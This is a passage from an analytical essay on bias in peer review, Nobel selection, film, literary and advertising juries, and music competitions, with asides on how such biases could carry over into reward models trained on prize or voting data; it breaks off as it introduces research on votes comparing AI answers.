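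The proof requires that one group's share of the candidates rise steadily with their chance of success. This can fail if one group's chances are much more spread out than the other's. In another of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank again applies the same 50 percent bar to everyone, but the more spread-out group gets fewer loans (38 against 50 percent) and repays more of them (67 against 62 percent). The combined test would then wrongly indicate bias against that group.

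Ibrahim and colleagues adapted this test to peer review. They grouped papers by prestige, by country, and by whether any author had a name they classified as female. For accepted papers, they compared four outcomes: citations, two measures of novelty, and a measure of how far a paper displaced earlier work. For rejected papers, they used the same four and added the standing of the venue that eventually published them. If the bar was too high for some group, its rejected papers should include good ones that do well elsewhere. With three groupings and nine outcomes, they made 27 comparisons.

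None of the 27 comparisons showed both a higher bar and a matching gap in acceptance. For prestige, the significant differences pointed toward a lower bar for less prestigious papers. At equal scores, these papers received fewer citations than the others, by 0.07 standard deviations among accepted papers and about 0.10 among rejected ones. Overall, 15 comparisons pointed toward a higher bar for the group in question, about the number expected by chance.

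The comparison by country shows why the second sign matters. Accepted papers from outside the rich Western democracies received slightly more citations than other accepted papers with the same scores, which would count as discrimination against them under an ordinary outcome test. But papers from these countries were, if anything, slightly more likely to be accepted than others with the same scores.

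This null result is somewhat informative, because the study could have detected moderate differences of around 0.15 standard deviations among accepted papers. But ten of the comparisons gave no usable estimate of uncertainty, and Ibrahim and colleagues could trace only 70 percent of the rejected papers. Using citations to measure quality is a more serious problem. If papers from famous institutions attract more citations than equally good papers from less prestigious ones, the less prestigious papers will look worse than they are, which could hide the effect of a higher bar for those papers. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how widely cited the authors already were, but acknowledge that prestige may still affect the outcomes.

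### Why accurate use of prestige would pass the test

A chair who uses prestige accurately would also produce an acceptance gap without failing the outcome test. This would be statistical discrimination. Take the earlier example, in which established laboratories' papers average 1, newcomers' papers average 0, and the best estimate is halfway between the reader's impression and the group's average. Suppose that the chair accepts every paper with an estimated quality of at least 1. An established laboratory's paper then needs to make an impression of 1, while a newcomer's needs an impression of 2:

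$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1, \qquad\qquad 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$$

Newcomers' papers are accepted less often than other papers that make the same impression, but the papers that barely get in have the same expected quality in both groups. An outcome test finds no difference between these barely accepted papers because the chair applies the same threshold of expected quality to both groups.

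If a chair underrated newcomers, their barely accepted papers would do better than other barely accepted papers. For example, if the chair believed newcomers' average was −0.5, a newcomer's paper would need an impression of 2.5 to be accepted, and its true expected quality would be 1.25. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it.

They therefore suggest that area chairs may be using names revealed by preprints as fairly accurate evidence of quality. This would explain the difference between 3.4 and 0.2 points better than the idea that chairs notice merits in the text, since chairs can read the text whether or not the authors posted a preprint. Double-blind review is meant to prevent chairs from using names this way, even when the names are accurate evidence of quality.

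### What the timing of preprints cannot show

In both 2026 studies, authors chose whether to post their papers early. In Zhao and colleagues' data, those who did came from better-ranked institutions. This difference alone doesn't explain the results, because both studies compare more and less prestigious authors separately among posted and unposted papers. But the results could be explained if more and less prestigious authors differ in which papers they choose to post.

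Prestigious laboratories might post their papers that deserve a 6 but not those that deserve a 5, while other laboratories' papers deserve a 5 whether posted or not. Ratings would then rise with prestige among posted papers and stay flat among the rest, even if reviewers did not know any authors' names. Selective posting could also create the gap at equal scores, if the posted papers from prestigious laboratories had merits that area chairs noticed but the average score did not reflect.

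For this reason, Zhao and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound on the effect of reputation. But a preprint reveals its authors only to reviewers who have seen it, which lowers the estimate. If 40 percent of the reviewers of posted papers knew who the authors were, and nobody else did, a difference of 0.19 points between the top and bottom tiers would mean an effect of 0.19 / 0.4, or about 0.5 points, on those who knew. The estimate could therefore be higher or lower than the effect of a visible name.

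An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning authors to post their papers before or after the decision. Elazar and colleagues recommend one, but note that enough authors would have to agree to be randomly assigned.

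## Nobel nominations and the choice of laureates

A Nobel committee always knows the candidate's name, whereas double-blind reviewers at ICLR learn an author's name only if something reveals it. The committee also knows who recommended the candidate, so the recommender's reputation can influence the decision as well.

### Nominators, committee and academy

According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nomination and selection of chemistry laureates*, the Nobel Committee for Chemistry starts the process each autumn by inviting thousands of scholars to propose candidates. Some people may nominate every year: members of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, members of the chemistry and physics committees, earlier laureates in those two fields, and chemistry professors at Nordic universities. Everyone else needs an invitation, and nobody may nominate themselves.

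The committee has five members, plus adjunct members with equal votes. After nominations close on 31 January, it picks preliminary candidates and asks experts to assess their work. In September it sends its recommendations to the academy, whose members choose the laureates by majority vote in October. The nominations and assessments stay secret for 50 years.

A scientist can miss the prize because nobody nominates her or because the committee prefers someone else, and different biases can affect each stage. Physics World's *Nobel population 1901–50* counts 598 people nominated for the physics or chemistry prize in that half-century, of whom 104 won. According to Physics Today's *How Nobel favorites have fared*, the physics committee chose the nominators' favorite in only 29 of the 60 years with an award between 1901 and 1966. In 1910, it passed over Henri Poincaré, who was on 59 percent of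 the ballots.

### Nominating compatriots

Gallotti and De Domenico (2019), in *Effects of homophily and academic reputation in the nomination and selection*, used the opened archives to build a network of almost 12,000 people and 17,000 nominations for the five original prizes from 1901 to 1965. Each link runs from a nominator to a person they nominated.

Nominators strongly favored people from their own country. Gallotti and De Domenico measured this by modularity, which here is the share of nominations that stayed within a country minus the share expected if nominators had ignored country. Modularity was 0.38 across all the prizes, a difference of 38 percentage points. It was highest for medicine and literature (0.44) and lowest for physics (0.28).

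Gallotti and De Domenico leave open whether nominators favored their compatriots out of patriotism or familiarity. A French chemist in 1910 would have known the work of other French chemists best. Either way, the committee's choice of nominators affects who is nominated. As nominators became more concentrated in a few countries, so did nominees, with a correlation of 0.68. Two series that both rise over time will correlate even if they are unrelated, so this figure alone isn't convincing. But the mix of nominees' countries also tended to change more in years when the mix of nominators' countries did, with a correlation of 0.47.

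The Second World War abruptly changed which countries nominators came from. Between 1936 and 1948, the numbers from Germany and France fell sharply, while the number from the United States grew. The British and Swedish numbers did not change significantly. German nominees and laureates also became rarer, and the United States came to dominate after the war.

Gallotti and De Domenico describe this as political exclusion of German scholars from the pool of nominators. But Hitler had forbidden Germans to accept the prize (*Physics Nobel nominees, 1901–70*, Physics Today), so some may have received invitations to nominate and not replied. Many of Germany's best scientists had also emigrated. German laureates would probably have become rarer even if the nominators had stayed the same, so the war is a poor natural experiment on how nominators affect the choice of laureates.

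The network also shows a preference by gender. About 24 percent of women's nominations went to women, compared with 5 percent of men's. Gallotti and De Domenico pooled the prizes for this comparison, so the difference may be partly because women were more common in some categories than in others, both as nominators and as nominees.

### A laureate's endorsement

Gallotti and De Domenico mainly compared nominees whom a former laureate backed in their first year of candidacy with all other nominees. Over 12 years of candidacy, those with a laureate's backing had on average a 250 percent higher probability of winning, which taken literally means they were 3.5 times as likely to win. Gallotti and De Domenico also describe some nominators as "central", but they did not give each nominator a centrality score.

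Nominees with many first-year nominations were more likely to have a laureate among their backers, but this doesn't fully explain why nominees backed by a laureate won more often. Nominees without a laureate's backing needed 2.75 times as many first-year nominations to win equally often.

Gallotti and De Domenico conclude that the committees trusted laureates' opinions more. This is plausible, but laureates may also have been better or quicker at spotting good work. Suppose that 35 percent of the people laureates nominate deserve the prize, and 10 percent of other nominees do. A committee that judged perfectly and never looked at the nominators' names would then produce the same 3.5-fold difference. Comparing nominees with equal numbers of nominations doesn't solve this, because those with a laureate's backing could still be more deserving.

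To separate the two explanations, a committee would have to judge some candidates without knowing who nominated them, and no such comparison exists. An outcome test might help. If committees held candidates backed by laureates to a lower standard, the winners among them should turn out to have done less important work than other winners. Gallotti and De Domenico did not run this test, which would need a measure of importance that laureates' opinions don't influence.

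Gallotti and De Domenico's second test counts the laureates in the largest connected part of the network, in which chains of nominations link everyone. There were 363. When they reassigned the prizes at random 50,000 times, the average was 314.5, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Chance can't explain the excess, but there are two explanations that don't involve bias. Winners received five nominations on average and other nominees two, so winners had more links to begin with. Winning also gives a scientist a lasting right to nominate, which adds more links. Laureates would therefore be overrepresented in this part of the network even if the committees ignored who had nominated whom.

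Other signs of a nominator's position predicted success. In Gallotti and De Domenico's data, people who had submitted more nominations were more likely to name winners. For the science prizes from 1901 to 1950, nominees supported by people in administrative positions were more likely to win in physics and chemistry, while those supported by distinguished academics were more likely to win in chemistry and medicine. The nominees' own citation records predicted winning in all three fields. The administrators' success is harder to attribute to good judgment, unless running an institute gave them a better view of the field.

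### A simulation and its countermeasures

Gallotti and De Domenico also built a model of how an early advantage for one group could persist. A nominator supports a candidate if

$$w\,q + (1 - w)\,S \ge h$$

where q is the candidate's merit, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and S is the similarity between candidate and nominator. The weight w says how much merit counts, and h is the threshold for support.

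In one simulation, the two groups are men and women, with S = 1 within a group, S = 0 between groups, w = 0.2 and h = 0.18. For candidates of the nominator's own gender, the left side is at least 0.8, which is above h, so the nominator supports all of them. For candidates of the other gender, 0.2q must be at least 0.18, so the nominator supports only those with merit of at least 0.9.

Gallotti and De Domenico point out that a mixed pool can improve the average merit of nominees, because nominators are selective about outsiders. With two groups of equal size, the supported candidates average 0.54, compared with 0.50 if all candidates belong to the nominator's group. This benefit is small, since a nominator who supported the same number of people purely on merit would reach an average of 0.725.

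The simulation starts with only male nominators. Every tenth step, it awards a prize by lottery, with each nominee's chance proportional to their number of nominations. Men's share of the prizes falls over time, but more slowly if recent laureates automatically become nominators, as they do in the real process. It falls faster if young people are favored when the other nominators are chosen. Gallotti and De Domenico therefore recommend inviting new, young experts to nominate.

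They also guess that the most effective single change would be a committee without national or gender preferences. The simulation can't test this because it replaces the committee with a lottery. In 2019, the Nobel committees began asking nominators to consider diversity in geography, gender and topic.

### Committee members who also nominate

*How the Nobel Committee for Chemistry Has Shaped the Nobel Prize* (Seeman, Amaya and Restrepo, 2025) examines 4,325 nominations for the chemistry prize from 1901 to 1970. It concludes that committee members' personal and professional biases heavily influenced the decisions.

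The number of nominations generally mattered. Three quarters of the unsuccessful nominees had four or fewer, while only a quarter of the laureates had seven or fewer. But among well-supported candidates, the number did little to decide who won. Christopher Ingold received 112 nominations from 78 people, more than any other chemist, and never won. R. B. Woodward received 111 and won in 1965. Francis Aston, Arthur Harden and Harold Urey, by contrast, each won with a single nomination.

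A late rise in support didn't distinguish laureates from non-laureates either. Among candidates nominated in at least two years, about 63 percent of each group received more nominations in their last year than in the year before.

The most frequent nominators were a few laureates and committee members. Committee members could nominate candidates and then help to judge them, and on average they did so over about 22 years. Most other academy members could also nominate for decades but rarely did. Svante Arrhenius, who sat on the physics committee but had great influence in chemistry, nominated ten people in the first two decades, and eight of them won.

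These success rates don't prove that the insiders' nominations caused the prizes. The committee can choose only from the nominees, so a member who already expected a candidate to win had a good reason to nominate him. Outsiders' nominees could also win often. Leopold Ružička, a laureate who belonged to neither the committee nor the academy, nominated 18 people, and 14 of them won.

The stronger evidence of bias comes from the historical research that Seeman and colleagues cite, especially R. M. Friedman's *The Politics of Excellence*, because counts of nominations don't show motives. Minutes of the committee's meetings up to 1950 show that some surges in nominations started inside the committee, often because of rivalries between members.

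Committee member Hans von Euler-Chelpin nominated himself, which today's rules forbid, and had to stay out of the committee's work. His colleague Theodor Svedberg then quickly put together a prize that could include him. Von Euler-Chelpin shared the 1929 prize with Harden, who had a single nomination.

Seeman and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that nationality mattered too. After the First World War, scientists boycotted colleagues from enemy countries, and nominators backed fewer candidates. The share of nominators whose candidates all won fell from 45 percent in the first two decades to 30 percent between the wars. Seeman and colleagues suggest that less agreement among nominators gave committee members more room to pursue their own agendas.

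All of this evidence is more than half a century old. In Science News' *Nobel Prizes honor great discoveries*, Juleen Zierath, a former chair of the medicine committee, describes current safeguards. Fifty people now choose the medicine laureates, so that no one person decides, and the organizers seek nominations from all over the world. Outsiders can't check how well this works until the records are opened.

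### Working with a laureate

Laureates often have close professional ties to one another. Tol's *The Nobel Family* (2023) traces the teachers of 727 laureates in the sciences and economics, and places 96 percent of them in one academic family tree. Lord Rayleigh, who won the physics prize in 1904, is an academic ancestor of 31 percent. These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many scientists who never won must also descend from the same teachers.

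Zikang Zhao of Nanjing University and his colleagues analyzed nominations from 1930 to 1970 and found that physicists who had worked with laureates were less likely to win, Chemistry World reports. Zhao suggests an "independence ceiling", meaning that the academy may doubt the originality of someone who worked closely with a laureate.

But the same pattern could appear if ties only helped people to get nominated. Suppose that merit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the committee gives a prize to every nominee above 0.9, whatever their ties. Nominators propose a laureate's collaborators if their merit exceeds 0.6, and other scientists only if it exceeds 0.8. The shares of nominees who win are then

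$$\text{collaborators: } \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 25\%, \qquad\qquad \text{others: } \frac{0.1}{0.2} = 50\%$$

Collaborators win half as often as other nominees, although the committee never held the tie against them.

Some collaborators also lost because their partner won for the joint work. Lester Germer, who helped discover electron diffraction, received 26 nominations, all shared with his collaborator Clinton Davisson. According to Physics Today's *How to almost win the physics Nobel*, Germer's chances ended in 1937, when Davisson shared the prize with a competitor, George Thomson. If the analysis includes such pairs, part of the apparent penalty comes from how the committee divided credit for one discovery.

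In computer science, by contrast, *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) found that researchers who went on to win several prizes had the highest share of prizewinners among their earlier collaborators, about 15 percent. They also started working with prizewinners sooner than others did. The study suggests that such collaborations raise the chance of winning, but talented researchers also attract distinguished collaborators more easily.

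### Students and co-authors in economics

Economists have tried harder to compare laureates with people who could have won. *Nobel begets Nobel* (Tol, 2023) compares laureates mainly with highly cited economists. Candidates were more likely to win if one of their students or fellow students had already won, but less likely if their professor had. The last result depends on adjusting for fellow students; without that adjustment, the estimate is positive and statistically insignificant.

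Tol suspects that new laureates nominate their former teachers and classmates. His findings support this, since only fellow students who had won within the past ten years made a significant difference to a candidate's chance of winning, and a prize had no consistent effect on the citations of the winner's academic relatives. He could not check whether the advantage disappears when the laureate dies and can no longer nominate, because nobody had won after a laureate student or classmate had died.

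In *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026*, Dolton and Tol (2026) extended the comparison to 374 laureates and other candidates. For each year, they first estimated which of 14 fields of economics was due for a prize. They then estimated which living candidates would win, using age, citations and many kinds of professional ties.

The prize rotated between fields in a partly predictable way, so a candidate's chances depended on which field was due to win. Rotation by itself should mostly add noise over the decades, but finance and game theory won more often than their share of candidates would suggest, while labor and trade won less often. A reward model trained on such prizes could therefore learn to prefer some topics.

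Two ties predicted winning fairly consistently across 26 versions of the analysis: having a student who had already won, and having a laureate, usually an older one, as a co-author. A candidate's general closeness to laureates in the wider networks of co-authors and colleagues did not consistently predict winning, and neither did sharing research interests with the committee members.

The result for students rests on only eight laureates who won after one of their students. All 26 versions use largely the same winners, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be. One explanation is that the students lobbied for their teachers. Another is that a prize for a student's work draws attention to the earlier work it built on, which may well deserve its own prize. For co-authors, Dolton and Tol mention mentoring, favoritism and the tendency of good economists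 to work together as possible explanations.

Dolton and Tol say that a causal estimate is impossible with such data. Yet they write that their results for students suggest a causal effect, because they get similar results when they compare winners only with candidates from the same field. This comparison doesn't suggest a causal effect, because two candidates in the same field can still differ in the quality of their work.

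Nomination letters would show whether laureates lobbied for their teachers. The 50-year secrecy period has passed for the earliest economics prizes, but the academy has not released the records, and Dolton and Tol received no reply when they asked for access.

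## Film, literary and other arts juries

Arts prizes are easier to study than Nobel Prizes because organizers usually announce who sat on the jury, and credits show who has worked with whom. In 2010, the director Quentin Tarantino headed the jury at the Venice Film Festival. According to BI Norwegian Business School, the jury gave the award for best film to his former partner Sofia Coppola, two awards to his longtime friend Alex de la Iglesia, and a special career award to his mentor Monte Hellman. When reporters asked whether he had favored his friends, Tarantino repeated an old warning that "a friend on the jury is your worst enemy", because the friend would be too embarrassed to give you a prize. The list of winners can't show whether friendship influenced the jury, since directors also befriend people whose films they admire.

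### Colleagues and Oscar nominations

Actors in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences choose the Oscar nominees for acting, and then the whole membership votes on the winners. *I'd Like to Thank the Academy, Team Spillovers, and Network Centrality* (Rossman, Esparza and Bonacich, 2009) analyzed 147,908 performances in eligible films from 1936 to 2005. Fewer than one percent received a nomination.

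An actor's chance of a nomination depended heavily on who else worked on the film. Rossman and colleagues estimate that it was 0.58 percent for a typical actor in a typical film. For the same actor with an elite team, meaning unusually many co-stars, writers and directors with earlier nominations, it was 4.42 percent. For a star with an earlier nomination and an elite team, it was 24 percent.

An actor's odds of being nominated were 3.4 times as high if the director had an earlier nomination. Each writer with an earlier nomination multiplied the odds by 1.4, and each such co-star by 1.2. Better actors presumably get to work with better directors, so Rossman and colleagues also compared different performances by the same actor. The factor for directors fell to 2.1 but remained significant. This comparison rules out the actor's lasting talent as an explanation, but an actor's best role may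 still be in a great director's film.

Actors' colleagues with earlier nominations often belong to the Academy, so they or their friends could be voting for people they know. Rossman and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because they found similar effects for the Golden Globes, whose voters aren't actors' peers.

That leaves talent and prestige. A good script improves an actor's performance by providing better lines. A famous writer's name may also persuade voters to watch the film and take it seriously, without improving the performance.

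The Hollywood blacklist helps show whether a writer's talent or prestige does more to help actors get nominated for awards. From the late 1940s, studios refused to hire writers with suspected communist ties, but some kept working under false names or through friends who took the credit. These secret writers could contribute talent but no prestige. Rossman and colleagues found 29 films with a secret contribution from a writer who had an earlier nomination. These contributions multiplied an actor's odds of a nomination by about 2.7, compared with 1.4 for writers who worked openly. This suggests that talent matters more, but the 95 percent interval for secret writers runs from about 0.7 to 10, so they may have had no effect.

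The makeup of a jury may also affect who wins. Bologna Business School's *Study finds that social ties influence who wins Hollywood movie awards* (2015) describes research by Cattani, Ferriani and Allison on twelve years of Hollywood awards. They found that juries of fellow professionals favored people at the center of the industry's network of collaborations, while critics did not. Fellow professionals may be biased toward insiders, or they may know more than critics about who did the good work on a film.

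### Making films for the jury

Oscar nominations also follow patterns that producers can copy. In Rossman and colleagues' data, the odds of an acting nomination were about seven times as high for dramas as for other films, and about three times as high for films about a real person. Coming out 100 days later in the year multiplied the odds by about 1.8. A release date can't improve a performance, but part of this effect must come from studios saving their best films for the end of the year.

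Producers have noticed the patterns in Oscar nominations and spent money to please the Academy. Rossman and Schilke built a measure of a film's "Oscar appeal" in *Close But No Cigar* to study films that seek prizes. According to The Conversation's *Eye on the prize*, films with high Oscar appeal were on average no more or less profitable than the rest, because some did well and others lost money. An AI model trained on Oscar nominations could copy the same patterns without the financial risk of making a film.

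### Do prizes predict lasting reputation?

If a jury rewards quality, its choices should still look good decades later. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, compared the best picture Oscar winners from 1950 to 1980 with three lists, made in the late 1990s, of the best films of all time. In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy did not choose the film that now has the highest reputation. In 1952, for example, it chose *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of the lists, and did not nominate *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three.

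Ginsburgh concludes that awards predict lasting quality badly, but his numbers also support a more favorable view of the Academy. It was good at finding a film that people would still admire, though much worse at choosing between several of them. Twenty of the 31 Oscar winners, or 65 percent, are on at least one list. The lists contain only 77 films from that period, or two to three per year, and Rossman's data include at least 121 eligible films in every year, so a film picked at random would have been on a list at most about 2 percent of the time.

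Winning the prize may have helped some films onto the lists. The people who compiled them knew which films had won, and Oscar winners had earned about 2.6 times as much from theaters as films in the sample without a nomination. Ginsburgh sees no particular reason why old awards would influence the later lists, but a film that more people have seen is more likely to be remembered.

For the Booker Prize, which goes to a novel in English, Ginsburgh counted how many editions of each shortlisted book came out 11 to 20 years after the award. Of 14 winners between 1969 and 1982, only three had more editions than every other book on their shortlist, and nine had fewer than at least one of them. Each shortlist had about five books including the winner, so choosing at random would have picked the book with the most later editions two or three times.

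The sample is small and the measure of quality is crude, but the result suggests that a reward model would learn very little about quality from a pair labeled "winner" and "shortlisted". It might learn more from a shortlisted book paired with one that the jury left off the shortlist, though Ginsburgh had no data on such books. He suggests that juries could name five nominees without ranking them.

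### Poets who give each other prizes

The poets Juliana Spahr and Stephanie Young listed the winners and judges since 1918 of forty American literary prizes worth at least $10,000. The American Conservative's *Are Literary Prizes Rigged?* quotes their essay at length. The 429 poets in their data won almost 800 prizes, and about a third of them won more than once, compared with 15 percent of the fiction writers. More than half of the poets had a degree from one of eight universities, including Harvard, Iowa and Stanford. About 60 percent of the winning poets who became judges had attended one of the same eight.

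Spahr and Young also found many poets who had rewarded each other. Robert Pinsky judged close to 40 prizes and sat on committees that gave three awards to his former student Carl Phillips. Louise Glück, who later won the Nobel Prize in Literature, received the Wallace Stevens Award from a committee whose members had all already won prizes she had helped judge.

These records don't include the poets who entered and lost, or whom the judges considered and rejected. Without them, nobody can tell how much an elite degree helps. If 10 percent of the serious candidates had a degree from the eight universities, a 50 percent share of the winners would mean that such a degree went with nine times the odds of winning:

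$$\frac{0.5/0.5}{0.1/0.9} = 9, \qquad\qquad \frac{0.5/0.5}{0.4/0.6} = 1.5$$

If 40 percent of the candidates had one, the factor would be only 1.5, and if half did, there would be no advantage. Even a real advantage could come from better teaching or from universities choosing talented students.

Returned favors are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Glück had helped award prizes to about 32 other poets. If organizers chose five judges at random from a circle of 100 prominent poets that included those 32, they would have about an 85 percent chance of choosing at least one of them, even if nobody ever returned a favor. The chance that all five would come from the 32 is only about 0.3 percent, so Glück's committee looks much more unusual. But Spahr and Young could pick their examples from hundreds of prizes, and some striking coincidences will occur among that many.

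Having so few judges may be a problem even if they are all honest. If the same few people choose the winners for decades, a reward model trained on their choices will learn their taste.

### Why readers' ratings fall after a prize

A prize can also lower later ratings of the winning book. Kovács and Sharkey (2014), in *The Paradox of Publicity*, compared Goodreads reviews of 64 books that had won or been shortlisted for a major literary prize. After the announcement, the winners attracted more readers, but their ratings fell more than those of the shortlisted books.

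Kovács and Sharkey give two reasons why a book's ratings fall after it wins a prize. The first is that most readers before the prize choose the book because it suits their taste, while many later readers choose it because it won, and more of them find that it isn't their kind of book. If 1,000 early readers rate a novel 4.2 on average and 1,000 new readers rate it 3.6, its average falls to 3.9 although nobody has changed their mind. The second is that some readers seem to be put off by popularity itself.

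In the music market, by contrast, visible popularity attracted more downloads. The two results are compatible because a download shows only that someone tried something, while a rating measures whether they liked it. A prize can therefore attract more readers to a book and still lower its ratings. Developers who train on public ratings would need to know who chose to read each book, as well as what those readers thought of it.

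### Friends, favors and cliques at an advertising award

The Silver Tag, a monthly Norwegian award for digital advertising, has the records that the poetry prizes lack. For *Friends, Gifts and Cliques*, Aadland, Cattani and Ferriani (2019) collected data on all 902 projects entered between May 2003 and April 2010, including the losers, and the names of the 1,734 people who worked on them. Each month, a jury could choose one winner and give honorable mentions to other projects. Seven juries of 4 to 11 successful professionals served over those seven years.

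Aadland and colleagues measured three kinds of relationship between the jury and a project's team. A *direct tie* means a juror had worked with someone on the team in the past two years. A *returned favor* means someone on the team had recently been a juror and rewarded someone now on the jury. A *clique* is a group in which any two people either have worked together or share a collaborator who is also in the group.

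They then estimated how each relationship affected a project's odds of getting any recognition (a mention or the award) and its odds of winning. They adjusted for the team's status and experience, the number of competing projects and a rough measure of quality. This measure combined the team's size, the number of technical specialist firms and whether several firms had worked together.

| Relationship with jurors | Odds of any recognition | Odds of winning |
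|---|---|---|
| Direct ties | Higher | No clear effect |
| Returned favors | Higher | Higher |
| Shared clique | Higher | Lower |

Each juror with a direct tie to a project raised its odds of recognition by about 30%. Among ties to jurors, only those that involved returned favors also helped a project win.

Aadland and colleagues suggest that jurors worry about looking biased, especially when they choose the winner. The organizers' press release features the winning team prominently, usually with a photograph, and mentions the other projects only briefly at the end. In interviews, one juror said he usually kept quiet about projects by former collaborators or praised other projects. But an account manager expected the team that knew the jurors to win if two projects were equally good.

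Projects with ties to jurors may have received more honorable mentions because they were better. Jurors had won about ten times as many awards as other professionals, and the people they worked with were probably better than average too. Adjusting for team size would miss much of this difference, because team size is a poor measure of an advertisement's quality. But better projects should also win more often, and projects with direct ties did not. Quality alone therefore doesn't easily explain the whole pattern, so the lack of an advantage in winning is more informative than the advantage in honorable mentions.

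Two further results fit the idea that jurors avoid looking biased. Direct ties helped less when a juror and someone on the team had previously won the award together, which would make the connection more visible. Aadland and colleagues also measured how many steps of collaboration separated each team from the jurors, and found that moderately close teams were more likely to win than either distant or very close ones. *The Social Structure of Consecration in Cultural Fields*, an earlier paper on the same award, reported a similar pattern.

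Some estimates are implausibly large. Taken literally, each returned favor multiplied the odds of recognition by more than 1,000. This can happen if almost every project with a returned favor received some recognition, or if the outcome leaked into the measure, which Aadland and colleagues describe as capturing "the extent to which jury members reward" such projects. The factor for winning, about 1.2 per favor, is more plausible. The negative effect of cliques on winning is also too large to be plausible, so its direction is more credible than its size.

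If this pattern holds, the same social tie could bias two datasets from one jury in opposite directions. A reward model trained to distinguish honorable mentions from rejected projects could learn to favor the styles of the jurors' circle, while one trained to distinguish winners from all other projects could learn to avoid those styles. Marking down a deserving friend to look fair is also a bias, because it isn't based on the work.

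### Public and private votes

*Reflecting glory or deflecting stigma?* (Aadland, Cattani and colleagues, 2020) reports another pattern in the Silver Tag data. When no juror had worked with the team, a team made up entirely of high-status professionals had 2.8 times the odds of being recognized compared with a team that had none. When two or more jurors had worked with the team, status made no clear difference. The paper then tests whether jurors hold back because they fear for their reputations. If so, they should hold back less when nobody can see their votes.

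To hold quality constant, the researchers ran two online swap tests with a 55-second commercial. Participants imagined that they were on an advertising jury and rated how willing they were to give the commercial an award, from 1 to 7. They read that its creators were either well-known experts or non-experts. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether participants had supposedly worked with some of the creators before. In the second, all participants had supposedly done so, and the researchers varied whether the other jurors would see their votes.

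| Experiment | Relationship and type of vote | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Strangers, public vote | 4.61 | 4.31 |
| First | Past collaborators, public vote | 4.37 | 4.81 |
| Second | Past collaborators, public vote | 4.25 | 4.58 |
| Second | Past collaborators, private vote | 4.42 | 4.44 |

In the first experiment, being an expert helped creators who were strangers to the judge and hurt those who had worked with the judge before. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.001), which is good evidence that a judge's relationship with a creator can reverse the effect of the creator's reputation.

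The second experiment provides weaker evidence. Experts scored significantly lower than non-experts when votes were public (p = 0.047) and about the same when votes were private. But the gap did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the experiment doesn't establish that privacy made a difference.

NYU Stern's press summary, *And The Winner Is… Dependent On Judging Accountability*, goes much further, reporting that high status and closeness to the jury improve a candidate's chances only when the jury deliberates in private. The second experiment doesn't support this. Experts had no advantage in private deliberations, and all the creators were past collaborators, so the experiment couldn't test whether closeness helped.

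Participants also had no real colleagues to offend and received about a dollar for taking part. Professional jurors have much more to lose, so public voting may affect them more strongly. Aadland and colleagues mention that jurors know each other's choices at the Cannes Film Festival but not at the Oscars. Future research could compare prizes like these, although they differ in many other ways. Public voting also has a drawback, because jurors who see each other's votes may copy them.

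### Playing first in a piano competition

The final of the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium comes much closer to an experiment. Twelve pianists each have a week to learn a new concerto that neither they nor the judges have heard before. Two pianists play each evening for six evenings, in an order the organizers draw by lot before the competition starts.

Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours analyzed the results of eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. Pianists who played on the first evening were less likely to reach the top ranks, as were those who played first on any evening. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, they point out that the order is unrelated to the pianists' ability. They attribute its effect to the judges, who may need time to get used to the new concerto and become less severe as they hear it again.

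The lottery matters because of what happens in ordinary jury records. In the earlier model of a contaminated rating, r = q + b·c + ε, suppose that someone simply compares ratings at different values of the cue c. If the noise is unrelated to the cue, the rating rises with each unit of the cue by

$$b + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q, c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

The second term is how much quality itself tends to rise with the cue. When c is the order of playing, the lottery makes this term zero on average, so the comparison gives b. When c is the number of jurors who have worked with a candidate, the term is probably positive, because good people tend to work together. If quality rises by 0.3 points for each such juror, ratings will also rise by 0.3 points even if the jury is fair and b is zero. Most jury records have this problem, and adding data from more prizes will not solve it.

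Even here, the order could affect the music as well as the judges. An orchestra that plays a new concerto twelve times in a week may improve, so later performances may really be better. If the competition is meant to measure the pianist's talent, the order would still be a non-quality factor, but it would be a weaker example of bias in the judges.

Ginsburgh and van Ours used the lottery a second time, to test whether a high rank helps a pianist's career or only reflects talent. Pianists who drew an unlucky position ranked lower for reasons unrelated to talent, so any later disadvantage should come from the rank. According to Ginsburgh, each place higher in the ranking added about 2.4 points to the ratings that critics later gave the pianist, on a scale from 0 to 48. This estimate also uses differences in rank between men and women, which are not random. If critics treat women differently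 for reasons other than rank, the estimate will be wrong.

But if rankings shape careers, later success is not an independent check on a jury. A pianist whom the judges overrated would get more recordings and better reviews, which would seem to confirm their ranking.

Asmat, Borowiecki and Law compared jury and audience choices in classical music competitions where the jury picks a winner and the audience votes for a favorite. Juries and audiences hear the same performances, so differences between their choices can't come from differences in playing. Women and musicians from the host country were less likely to be the jury's first choice, but neither group was less likely to win the audience prize. This doesn't show whether the juries or the audiences were biased. For example, juries might judge local musicians too harshly because they don't want to look partial, or local audiences might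 support a musician from home who played less well.

Musicians who won the audience prize were also more likely to win later competitions, while the jury's first choice did not predict later wins. This may not reflect poor judgment by the experts, because a musician who has won a major competition has less reason to enter another.

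## What sways people who compare AI answers

Unlike jurors in the arts, people who compare AI answers usually don't know whose work they are judging, because sites such as Arena reveal the models' names only after the vote. Without an author's reputation to go by, voters may look for signs of a reliable source in the answer itself, such as citations or a confident tone. They may also prefer answers that are more pleasant to read.

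### How researchers measure what wins votes

Voters rarely explain their choices, so researchers look for features that winning answers share. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did this with 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare AI answers. They used the Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for differences between the two answers:

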